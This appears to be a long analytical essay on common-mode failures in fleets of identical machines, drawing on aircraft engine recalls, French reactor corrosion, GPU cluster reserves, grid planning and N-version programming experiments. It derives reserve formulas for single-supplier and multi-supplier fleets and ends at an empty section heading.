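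By late 2026 the crisis was easing but not over. RTX reported in July that groundings of the A320neo version had fallen by 25% since the start of the year. JetBlue, an American airline, had only four aircraft grounded by engine shortages at the end of June, according to Airways Magazine. In November Aviation Week's *GTF Performance Improvements Better Than Leap’s, Wizz Air CEO Says* described groundings at Wizz Air as easing too. In October, more than three years after Pratt & Whitney's recall, the powder inspections were still going on, as were inquiries by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *RTX Beats Q3 2026 EPS by 27%* (2026).

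Some of the relief came when Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 with 114 A320-family aircraft. Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Three Months After Spirit Airlines Bankruptcy* (2026) found that its engines often went to new users faster than its aircraft did.

### Out of service without being broken

Most of the machines in these episodes never broke. In each case the owner or the regulator withdrew or restricted machines because nobody could rule out the flaw. The 787's control units failed in a laboratory. EDF's first rounds of inspection found cracks in five reactors, but the company scheduled work on 16. Airlines sent engines to the workshop to check whether their disks were sound.

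To issue an order like the one for the 787, the FAA has to find that a dangerous condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A fault in one unit is then evidence that the others of its design may be unsafe too, including those that have run for years without trouble. In a mixed fleet, the same discovery would affect fewer machines.

How many machines the owner must withdraw depends on how precisely it can identify the suspect ones. HPE could go by model number and firmware version, which a script can read in seconds. EDF needed months of laboratory work before it could sort its reactors by pipe layout, and in the meantime it had to shut some of them to inspect them. For a jet engine, the owner needs to know which disks it contains and when their powder was made, and confirming that a disk is sound means taking the engine apart. Manufacturing records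 can therefore limit a grounding to the, say, 200 engines that contain a bad batch, when the maker might otherwise have to ground every engine from those years.

A large advantage of withdrawing machines as a precaution is that the owner chooses when to do it. EDF spread its repairs over two years, and the FAA gave airlines 12 months to install Boeing's software. At worst, airlines had 28% of the aircraft with the faulty type of engine out of service, which was painful but left the rest flying. If they had waited, most disks would probably have lasted, but a few might have burst in flight, and a regulator might then have grounded all of these aircraft overnight.

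Shutting down suspect machines can leave healthy ones idle for much longer than a broken one would be. An operator that plans its spares from the rate at which its machines break will not have allowed for this. The grounded 787s would not have appeared in a record of breakdowns, and neither would a reactor that EDF closed for new pipes and found to be free of cracks. Shutting down suspect machines also requires enough other capacity to do without them, which is why ASN had argued since 2013 for margins in the French power system.

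The evidence from these cases doesn't settle whether the precautions were excessive. Where a failure would be catastrophic, a fleet can be dangerous even if only one machine in 100 is faulty, and nobody knows in advance which one it is. The case for precaution was clearer for storage drives, because updating them took little effort and every affected drive that kept the old firmware would eventually have failed.

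### The queue for repairs

Software flaws are quick to remove once the supplier has a fix, because an update can go to ten thousand drives almost as easily as to one. Faults in pipes and engine disks take longer to fix because the work needs workshops, trained people and new parts, which exist in the quantities that normal wear requires. A fleet-wide fault sends everyone to the same few places at once.

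A little arithmetic shows why recovery takes years. Suppose the world's workshops can handle 1,000 engines a year and routine maintenance brings in 900. A recall then adds 1,200 engines. The workshops have room for only 100 extra engines a year, so the backlog takes 12 years to clear. In general the time needed is

T = B / (C − D)

where B is the backlog, C the yearly capacity and D the routine demand. Because C and D are close together, small changes in either have large effects, as the table shows for the same recall.

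| Yearly capacity | Room beyond routine work | Years to clear 1,200 engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,100 | 200 | 6 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 4 |
| 1,400 | 500 | 2.4 |

These numbers are invented, but the real workshops had the same problem, because early wear had already raised routine demand for work on geared turbofans before the powder recall began. The improvement in 2026 came from higher repair output. RTX reported that its second-quarter repair output was more than 40% higher than a year earlier, and that each engine spent 23% less time in the shop.

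The length of each visit also matters. The number of engines in workshops at any moment equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the days each one stays. IATA estimates that geared turbofans made about 1,000 visits in 2025. A good workshop can do the powder inspection in 120 days, and at that pace about 330 engines would be off the wing at any time. Some visits took as long as 300 days, and if all of them had, the figure would have been about 820. Longer visits alone would account for the extra 490 engines, enough for 245 twin-engined aircraft.

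The workshop visits stayed long for several reasons. Spare engines ran out, so aircraft had to wait for their own engines to come back. Parts were scarce, and workshops preferred large jobs, which earn more than quick inspections, so some airlines had to ship their engines to other continents. IATA also blames engine makers for restricting independent workshops' access to licences and parts. IATA represents airlines, which want cheaper repairs, so its account of the causes is not neutral, but the long delays are not in dispute.

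Pratt & Whitney's engine repairs for grounded aircraft also competed with its production of new engines, because both needed the same new parts and Airbus was waiting for engines to install on finished aircraft. Leeham News (2026), an aviation news service, described tensions between Airbus and Pratt & Whitney over how the engine maker divided its limited material. RTX told investors in April 2026 that it would keep balancing repairs and new engines. Every disk that Pratt & Whitney sends to a workshop returns an existing aircraft to service and delays a new one, so the flaw could also affect an airline that had no faulty engines but was waiting for a delivery.

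The stopgaps also made the queue longer. An airline that keeps an old aircraft flying while its replacement is grounded must maintain the old engines. Fox describes how late deliveries lead to older fleets, which need more workshop visits and so increase competition for parts and repair slots. The CFM56, the most common engine on the previous generation of short-haul aircraft, was in its busiest period of maintenance at the same time, with about 2,000 visits in 2025. Old aircraft gave IndiGo a reserve, but they used some of the same labour and parts that the new ones were waiting for.

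Slow repairs also make unrelated faults more likely to overlap. Suppose two unrelated kinds of engine each suffer a fleet-wide fault about once in 20 years. If repairs take two weeks, the chance that one fault arrives while the other is still being repaired is about 0.2%. If they take three years, it is about 15%. Air New Zealand had such an overlap. FlightGlobal reported that the airline had up to 11 jets grounded in 2025, a third of the fleets concerned, because of problems with both its Pratt & Whitney engines and the Rolls-Royce engines on its Boeing 787s. The two makers' faults were separate, and with quick repairs the airline would probably have dealt with them one after the other.

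## How much reserve does a uniform fleet need?

Airlines and EDF got through their fleet-wide faults on capacity they happened to have, such as old aircraft due for retirement or power from neighbouring countries. An operator planning for such a fault needs two reserves of very different sizes. The *everyday reserve* replaces machines that break for unrelated reasons, and is usually a small share of demand. The *common-mode reserve* keeps the work going when a whole type of machine stops, and can be as large as demand.

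### Spares for everyday breakdowns

The everyday reserve depends on how often machines fail and how quickly the work resumes. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, estimates it from two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with more than 1,000 Nvidia GPUs. A server in Delta ran for 67 hours on average between GPU errors and took 0.3 hours to recover, so its availability was 67 / 67.3, or about 99.5%. That is about seven minutes of downtime a day.

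The researchers then simulated a training job that runs for a month on 800 GPUs and needs all of them to make progress. With a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour and a recovery time of 40 minutes, the job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20%, at a cost of more than $1 million a month. With a recovery time of five minutes, 5% was enough. Raising availability from 99.5% to 99.9% also cut the reserve from 20% to 5%. Cui and colleagues calculated that Delta could reach 99.9% if it got rid of its worst GPUs and a few common kinds of hardware error.

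The 20% reserve is probably too high for a well-run cluster. The researchers deliberately counted every GPU error as an interruption, and a few bad GPUs caused many of the errors. Excluding the worst GPUs raised the average time between errors from 67 hours to 190. The result is also hard to reproduce by hand. If each of 800 GPUs has a 1% chance of failing in any hour and is out for 40 minutes, only five or six are out at a time on average, and the paper does not explain why the cluster would then need 160 spares. The simulation is better evidence that fast recovery reduces the number of spares needed than it is for the 20% figure.

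Pattabiraman and colleagues got a much lower figure from their own simulator, in which 4,160 servers were enough for a job on 4,096, a reserve of 1.6%. They assumed an average server fails on about 1.75% of days, about one-fourteenth of the rate in the Delta simulation. Their settings were also hypothetical, though they chose failure rates in line with those Meta has published for one of its large training runs.

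Delta also had eight system-wide outages during the study. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. None came from GPU errors, and 160 spare GPUs would not have prevented any.

### Losing a whole type

The size of the common-mode reserve follows from a short calculation. Let D be the demand, measured in machines, and C the number of machines the operator owns. If m suppliers each provide an equal share, every supplier accounts for C/m machines. When one supplier's machines all stop, C − C/m are left, and these must still meet the demand. Setting C(1 − 1/m) equal to D gives

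C = D × m/(m − 1)

and the reserve, as a share of demand, is 1/(m − 1). An operator that needs 10,000 machines must own 20,000 if it has two suppliers, 15,000 if it has three and 13,333 if it has four. With one supplier the formula divides by zero, because identical spares stop along with everything else.

The surviving machines still break in the ordinary way, so the operator also needs the everyday reserve. With two suppliers and an everyday reserve of 1.4%, the operator needs 10,140 machines from each supplier instead of 10,000.

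Splitting a fleet equally among its suppliers is the cheapest way to withstand the loss of any one of them. If the largest supplier provides a share s of the fleet, meeting demand D without it takes a total capacity of D/(1 − s), which is lowest when the shares are equal. A buyer that splits its fleet 80 to 20 would need capacity of five times demand to get through the loss of its main supplier. In practice nobody buys that much, so a small second supplier mostly protects a small amount of essential work.

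Many faults disable only part of a type, as the cracks in French reactor pipes did. If a fault takes out a fraction f of one supplier's machines, the operator loses C × f/m, and the capacity it needs is

C = D/(1 − f/m)

The table gives the reserve as a percentage of demand.

| Equal suppliers | Fault stops all of one type | Fault stops half | Fault stops a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no reserve is enough | 100% | 33% |
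| 2 | 100% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 14% | 7% |

The owner of a uniform fleet can protect against partial faults by buying spares of the same model, if they have some idea how much of the fleet a fault could disable. When groundings of aircraft with the geared turbofan engine peaked, 28% of those aircraft were in storage. An airline that flew only those aircraft and had the same share in storage would have needed 39% more aircraft than its timetable required.

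The reserve depends only on f/m, the share of the fleet that one fault can remove, so halving f has the same effect as doubling m, the number of suppliers. An operator with a single supplier can sometimes lower f by mixing production batches or firmware versions, but a mistake in the basic design will be present in every batch and version.

The formulas assume that any machine can take over any job, which is often untrue of accelerators, and that only one fault occurs at a time. To survive the loss of two suppliers out of m, an operator needs a capacity of D × m/(m − 2), which is three times demand with three suppliers and twice demand with four. Slow repairs make overlapping faults much more likely, as Air New Zealand found with its two makes of engine.

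Deferring work can also reduce the reserve an operator needs. If half of the work is essential and the rest can wait, an operator with two equal suppliers needs no common-mode reserve, because either half of the fleet can do the essential work. With three equal suppliers, up to two thirds of the work can be essential. Deferring work doesn't help an operator with one supplier, because a complete common-mode fault stops its whole fleet.

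### What a second type does not change

Diversity does not reduce the capacity an operator loses on average. Suppose a fleet has no reserve, and each type of machine has a 5% chance each year of a fault that stops every machine of that type, independently of the other types. With one type, the operator loses the whole fleet in 5% of years, so the average yearly loss is 5% of the fleet. With the fleet split evenly between two types, it loses both in 0.25% of years and exactly one in 9.5%, so the average is 0.25% × 1 + 9.5% × ½, which is also 5%.

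If each of m types fails with probability q, the average loss is q regardless of m, but the standard deviation is the square root of q(1 − q)/m. The table shows the values for q = 5%.

| Equal types | Years with some loss | Years with total loss | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 5% | 12.6% |
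| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 5% | 10.9% |

An operator that moves from one type of hardware to four should expect nearly four times as many incidents. Managers who judge the change by incident count will conclude that it made things worse, and the benefit won't show until a year when the old fleet would have stopped altogether.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm grows with the loss. Call the cost of losing the whole fleet L(all) and the cost of losing half of it L(half). One type costs q × L(all) a year on average. Two types cost q² × L(all) + 2q(1 − q) × L(half). Subtracting q² × L(all) from both and dividing by q(1 − q) shows that two types are cheaper when

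L(all) > 2 × L(half)

Splitting the fleet between two hardware types therefore reduces the expected loss when losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half, before counting the added expense of diversity. This condition doesn't depend on q, the probability of the fault, which affects only the size of the gain. The condition also holds if the two types sometimes fail together through a shared flaw, but the gain shrinks as joint failures become more common and disappears if the types always fail together.

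Losing all of a city's buses is clearly more than twice as bad as losing half. If half of them stop, the rest run crowded and skip the quiet routes, but if all of them stop, some people cannot get to work or to a hospital. A company that rents out machines by the hour loses half its income with half its fleet, so using two types only makes its income steadier. In a training job that needs every chip, losing half the chips is as bad as losing them all. Spreading that job over two types almost doubles the chance of a stoppage, so an operator that wants diversity should keep each job on one type and run different jobs on different types.

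If the operator with two types owns twice the machines it needs, losing one type causes no shortfall, and its average shortfall drops from 5% of demand to 0.25%. If the operator with one type buys just as many machines, its average shortfall stays at 5%. Smaller reserves help proportionally less. If the operator with two types has a third more machines than it needs, losing one type leaves it short by a third of demand instead of half.

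### The French regulator's argument

In April 2013 Pierre-Franck Chevet, then the head of the French nuclear regulator ASN, applied this reasoning to a whole country. He told a parliamentary committee that a generic fault, one common to reactors of the same design, could lead ASN to stop several of them at once. According to ASN's *La lettre de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2013), Chevet called this situation "plausible" and said the power system needed margins for it.

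ASN gave its reasons a month later in a formal opinion for a national debate on energy policy, reprinted in the newsletter Gazette nucléaire. French nuclear plants are so alike that each can learn from what happens at the others. For the same reason, a serious defect could be present in many reactors, and nobody can rule this out in advance. ASN might then have to suspend those reactors without delay, and a country with no margins would run short of electricity, with severe social and economic consequences. ASN therefore asked for margins in production, from any source, and in consumption.

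Corrosion cracks provided a real example eight years later. ASN made the same point about standardisation in its report on 2023. ASNR, which took over ASN's work in 2025, repeats it in its report on 2025, writing that the power system must have enough margin to cope with a serious generic flaw that stops several reactors at once, as the cracks did.

The strongest point in the argument, which ASN left implicit, is that reserve capacity lets a regulator base safety decisions on safety evidence. A regulator that knows closing ten reactors will cause blackouts has a reason to wait for more evidence, and so do the ministers who will contact it.

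Neither the opinion nor the later reports give a figure for "sufficient" margins. The formula for partial faults gives a rough one if s is the share of supply that comes from one type, which makes the needed capacity D/(1 − f × s). According to EDF (2026), reactors produce about 70% of French electricity. If a flaw stopped 16 of the 56 reactors, or 29%, France would lose about 20% of its supply and would need a reserve of about 25%, including imports and any demand that could be postponed. Covering the loss of all the reactors would take a reserve of 233%, which no country would pay for. The calculation uses shares of yearly production and treats all reactors as the same size, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

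ASNR also worries that many of EDF's reactors could reach the end of their lives at about the same time, because most of them started up in the 1980s. A new power station takes years to build, so the regulator's regular safety review, which covers only the next ten years, gives too little warning. ASNR therefore asked EDF to study early whether its reactors could run to 60 years and beyond, and planned to identify any obstacles by the end of 2026.

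*Nuclear Power reduced to 50 %*, a paper by the pro-nuclear campaign group Sauvons le climat, objected to a plan to diversify French electricity by cutting the nuclear share to half. It argues that the fleet is already diverse because its reactors belong to several series of different sizes, and that replacing them with wind and solar power would make supply less secure. The first claim is partly right, since differences between the series kept the worst of the corrosion to 16 reactors, but one flaw still affected two series.

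*Fonctionnement du système électrique* (2026), a study by RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, gives some support to the point about wind. It describes long windless spells as a common mode that becomes more important as Europe builds more turbines. Its simulations also show the value of different sources. In them, a windless spell alone did not leave France short of power, even when Germany was, but shortages became a serious risk when the spell coincided with a cold wave or low reactor output.

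### How grids size their reserves

Power grid operators have sized reserves for decades, mostly with two rules. The first, for sudden failures, is to hold enough fast reserve to replace the largest single loss they consider credible, such as a big power station dropping off the grid. The countries of continental Europe together keep 3 gigawatts (GW) ready to respond within seconds, roughly the output of two large reactors.

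This rule works well for scattered failures, because two unrelated breakdowns in the same few minutes are rare and operators can rebuild the reserve before the next one. But it depends only on the size of the largest unit, so it requires the same fast reserve for a country with 56 identical reactors as for one with 56 different ones. In the summer of 2022, France had about 15 GW less nuclear capacity available than normal, from all causes, or five times the whole continent's fast reserve. The shortage also lasted far too long for a reserve meant to bridge minutes or hours. According to RTE, availability was at historically low levels in both 2022 and 2023.

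The other rule is about having enough power stations. French law lets supply fall short of demand for an average of three hours a year, and lets the operator cut customers off for an average of two. RTE simulates the French and European systems hour by hour, with many combinations of weather and power station outages, to calculate how much capacity would keep the average within the limit.

The average number of hours of shortage per year doesn't measure how severe the shortages are. Suppose one country is 2% short of power for three hours every winter. Another has no shortage for 19 years and then, because of a fleet-wide fault, is 30% short for 60 hours. Both average three hours a year, so both meet a three-hour standard, but over the 20 years the second country's shortfall in electricity is about 15 times as large. The difference in harm is even larger if harm rises faster than the shortage,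 as it does when hospitals and water pumps lose power.

The result also depends on how the model represents outages. Suppose each of 56 reactors is unavailable 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, so about 11 are out on average. The chance that 27 or more are out at once, the usual 11 plus another 16, is about one in 500,000. A planner who relied on that calculation would hold no reserve for such an event, even though the corrosion made 16 reactors suspect at the same time.

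RTE avoids the crudest form of this mistake by calculating the need for capacity at three levels of average winter reactor availability: 46 GW (low), 51.5 GW (central) and 55 GW (high). In a scenario of fast electrification, France needs 2 to 4 GW of new capacity by 2030 in the central case. The low case adds 5 to 6 GW to that need, and the high case eliminates it. The assumption about reactor availability therefore matters more than the three-hour rule itself.

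RTE reports a low case, separate from the average, in which the reactors do badly, but the legal limit does not require anyone to build for it. The 46 GW is close to the lowest level on record, from the winter of the corrosion repairs. The range excludes a worse flaw, such as one that forced all 16 reactors to stop in January. France has had only one generic fault on this scale, so planning for the worst year so far is less sensible than it would be with a longer record.

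A better rule for common-mode faults would have the planner choose a hardware type, assume that all or a stated fraction of it stops for a stated time, and check that the rest of the fleet could carry the essential load. This rule needs no estimate of probability, which is useful when there is almost no evidence for one. But it gives no guidance on which events are too far-fetched to plan for, so a cautious planner could use it to justify almost any expense.

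### Capacity that stands idle

The obvious objection to a common-mode reserve is that it goes unused in most years. France is a good test because it has had more electricity than it can use since the crisis of 2022 and 2023. According to RTE, French short-term electricity prices were below zero for 359 hours in 2024 and 513 hours in 2025. EDF held back about 33 terawatt-hours of nuclear output in 2025, mostly because it could not sell the power at a worthwhile price.

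Too much capacity can make a power system harder to run, which is a drawback of larger reserve margins. In its central case for 2026–27, RTE expects about 200 hours a year in which it will have to use new or exceptional measures to cut production to match demand.

But much of this surplus can't serve as a reserve, because it comes in the middle of the day, especially on spring and summer weekends, when the sun shines and factories are closed. RTE finds that the risk of shortage is in winter, with about half of it between 7 and 10 a.m. and between 5 and 8 p.m., when solar panels produce little or nothing.

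France's present margin is also largely luck, because demand is still well below its 2014–2019 level. If electrification speeds up, RTE expects the margin to shrink by about 10 GW between 2026 and 2030. Even if electrification is slow, RTE's forecast that France will have enough power depends on keeping about 13 GW of existing gas, oil and other thermal plants open, and those will stay open only if somebody pays them to be available.

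The owner of a reserve can also sell the power it produces. RTE's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026) describes French net exports as historically high for the first half of a year. A country that exports in normal times can keep that power at home in an emergency, though its foreign customers may then run short. RTE also avoids relying on spare capacity abroad for French security, because the owners of those power stations might close them.

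In computing, spare servers can do less urgent jobs until they are needed, as in the clusters that Pattabiraman and colleagues model. An operator could keep a reserve against common-mode failure this way by owning 10,000 accelerators from each of two suppliers and giving half of the combined fleet's capacity to urgent work and half to work that can wait. If either type fails, the operator stops the work that can wait and runs the urgent work on the other type. No accelerator is idle in normal times. The drawbacks are the delay to less urgent work and the expense of making the urgent jobs run on both types.

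An operator that counts postponable work as its reserve should ask how much of that work could wait as long as the slowest repair. Most companies can put off some computing for a day, and a firmware fault may last no longer than that. But replacing a flawed chip could take a year or more, and few jobs that seem postponable on the first day still are after six months. The reserve is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

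## How independent is a second supplier?

The reserve calculations for a mixed fleet assume that a fault in one type of hardware doesn't change the chance of a fault in the other. On that assumption, two types that each stop in 5% of years stop together in only 0.25% of years. If the types tend to fail together, the second one gives less protection. Designing the same chip dozens of times to test this assumption would be too expensive, but researchers can have people write the same small program dozens of times, so the best experiments come from software.

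### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, a way to protect software against its own flaws. Several teams independently write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. It is the software counterpart of buying from several suppliers, and it works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

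Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not weed out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

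The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times at these rates. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases where eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180. One program failed on 231 test cases for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same cases. The students also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, which appeared in programs from both.

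### The critics

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming. They thought the problem was too small, the testing too light and the students too loosely organised, and they expected rigorous development to remove most of the faults. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which found 82 faults in six programs before acceptance, with only one identical pair.

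In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence should be judged by whether programs fail on the same input, not by whether their faults are identical, because different faults can cause programs to fail together. Identical faults can also cause few shared failures. In their own experiment, four students wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this mistake made programs fail together only eight times. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had ever tested for independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

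The reply comes from one side of a bitter quarrel, but a later experiment led by NASA's David Eckhardt strongly supports it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* found that the experiment's 20 programs did not fail independently either. Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the experiment.

The critics were probably right that method matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures sharply reduced the number of coincident failures. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found is therefore not universal.

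Using several versions still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs that voted failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs. That is roughly an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Of those, 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, about 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

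Programs that seemed very different often had the same failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ if the points form an obtuse triangle.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million cases, and the average group of three failed 131 times. If failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once in a million cases. Ron and colleagues see the improvement as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs outvote it. Voting probably helped much less among the other 47 programs.

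In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, in which 12 AI models solved 224 programming problems. The choice of source mattered more than the choice of language. Voting among three or five programs gave 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30% if all the programs came from one model. A second source therefore helped more than additional programs from the first.

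### From programs to chips

Hardware, unlike software, wears out. According to the NASA study, engineers generally accept that copies of a machine wear out independently, which is why redundancy works so well against wear. That reasoning does not apply to design mistakes, because every copy has them.

A modern chip is this kind of design. Its engineers write its logic in a specialised programming language and test it against a specification, much as the students did. Engineers at rival firms have often studied the same textbooks, and they all find the same rare conditions hard, so it is reasonable to expect their mistakes to overlap too. The size of the overlap is harder to infer, because the students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines and a large chip is far more complicated.

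Three models explain why separately built things fail together. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published one for software in 1985, and R. P. Hughes published one for hardware in 1987. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the software model to deliberately different designs in 1989, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) did the same for the hardware model.

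Eckhardt and Lee started from the difficulty of each input. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The term (E[θ])² is what independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive, so the programs fail together more often than chance allows even though the teams never spoke.

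Hughes's model has the same mathematics, with operating conditions in place of inputs and identical components in place of programs. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps, so the next one is more likely to fail too. The correlation r between the failures of two identical machines is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure probability.

Littlewood and Miller gave each design its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that one unit of each design fails is then

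P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two designs do badly in the same conditions and negative if one does well where the other does badly.

Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold, and a unit of design A fails on 1.9% of hot days and 0.1% of cold days, or 1% of days overall. The table pairs this unit in turn with three other units, each of which also fails on 1% of days.

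| Second unit | Fails on hot days | Fails on cold days | Both units fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another A | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.0181% |
| A different design that is also weak in heat | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0145% |
| A different design that is weak in cold | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.0019% |

If the two units failed independently, they would fail together 0.01% of the time. Pairing A with the design that is weak in cold gives about a fifth of that rate, because on any given day at least one of the two units is in conditions that suit it. Pairing A with the design that shares its weakness in heat gives a rate only a fifth lower than pairing it with a second A. A buyer who knew only that each product fails 1% of the time could not tell these two suppliers apart.

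Littlewood doubts that negative covariance is common in practice. In his example, which uses invented data on emergency equipment, a mixed pair fails 6.6% of the time, while the two identical pairs fail 9.1% and 7.6% of the time. If failures were independent, the rate would be 2.9%.

A mixed pair fails no more often than a pair of As and a pair of Bs do on average. This follows from expanding (θ_A − θ_B)², whose average can't be negative. If a buyer has no reason to prefer two As to two Bs, one of each is therefore at least as good as either.

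That result does not hold when one product is clearly worse. If B fails three times as often as A in every condition, a mixed pair fails three times as often as two units of A. Both the second supplier's quality and its difference from the first therefore matter.

### What rival chips share

Two products can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier further up the chain. A factory, component or program that both depend on is a *shared layer*.

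The beta factor used earlier for pumps also applies to suppliers. Suppose two suppliers' hardware each stops in 5% of years, and one of those five percentage points comes from a shared layer whose failure stops both. The chance of losing both in a year is then about 1.16%, almost five times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. With a third supplier that depends on the same layer, the chance of losing all three is still 1.01%.

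Accelerators have several such layers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own accelerators but mostly rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and it earned about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it. SK Hynix alone sold more than half in 2025.

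Few accelerators have a truly separate second factory. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, which helps if an earthquake or a blockade closes the plants in Taiwan. But the Arizona plant uses TSMC's process, and at that stage its chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Tesla announced that both TSMC and Samsung would make its AI5 chip for cars and robots, but both versions have the same logic, so a logic error would appear in both. Huawei's Ascend chips, which come mainly from the Chinese foundry SMIC, are more independent, but few operators outside China use them.

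A stoppage at TSMC would halt deliveries of new accelerators, including replacements, from nearly every brand, but those already running would keep running. A hidden manufacturing defect would be worse, because it could cause chips from rival designers that use the same process to fail in service. Chips from different generations of the process are less likely to share such a defect.

The shared foundry also matters when only one brand is faulty. If Nvidia had to replace a flawed chip, it would need factory time at TSMC, and so would AMD if Nvidia's customers turned to it for substitutes. Airlines were in a similar position when Pratt & Whitney's repairs and new engines needed the same parts.

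Operators need a larger reserve when different brands of accelerator share a component, such as memory. With two equal brands, a fault that stops half of one brand's machines requires a reserve of 33%. But if half of each brand's accelerators have memory from the same maker and that memory fails, half of the fleet stops and the operator needs a reserve of 100%, the same as with a single brand. Using several memory makers within each brand would protect against this fault better than adding a third brand of chip with the same mix of memory.

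### How engineers build in real differences

Aircraft makers have to design computers that won't all fail together. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers of identical design, and each contains three "lanes" that do the same calculations on different processors: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. According to FlightGlobal, the lanes also have different power supplies and different connections to the aircraft's data network. A computer can keep running after losing one lane but shuts down if it loses a second.

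Boeing's design keeps all three computers working if any one processor type fails. A flaw that stopped every Intel chip, for example, would disable one lane in each computer. If a second type, such as the Motorola chips, then failed as well, all three computers would shut down.

The software is less diverse than the hardware. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review for the British Ministry of Defence, reports that Boeing set up separate programming teams on an earlier project, the 7J7, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. On the 777, all the teams used the same programming language, and most of the difference between lanes comes from the processors and the compilers that translate code for them.

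The Airbus A320's flight controls use two types of computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and software. On one flight before 1993, the air conditioning failed on an aircraft where the computers of one type came from a batch with a part that could not withstand the required temperatures. Both of those computers stopped, and the other type took over. This is about the best case for a second supplier, because the common-mode fault was in a component and did not affect the other type. But one incident in 1.5 million flight hours is little evidence of how well two types protect against mistakes in requirements that they share.

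Nuclear regulators take a similar view of shared requirements. The NRC does not accept a different manufacturer's name as enough, and it warns that several versions of a program written from the same requirements may not fail independently. In a common position quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, an international group of regulators admits that the choice of methods for achieving diversity rests on engineering judgement, with limited support from research. Wood and colleagues say the central question is how much diversity is enough, and they found no objective measure that could answer it. In one American case, the regulator's doubts about common-cause failure considerably delayed a plant's digital upgrade, and the plant eventually had to add different systems.

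Knight and Leveson drew a practical lesson from hardware engineers, who look for ways everything could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than counting on separate teams to avoid the same mistake. For a buyer of accelerators, this means choosing a second supplier for specific differences from the first, such as a different memory maker or type of cooling.

### Tracing the shared layers

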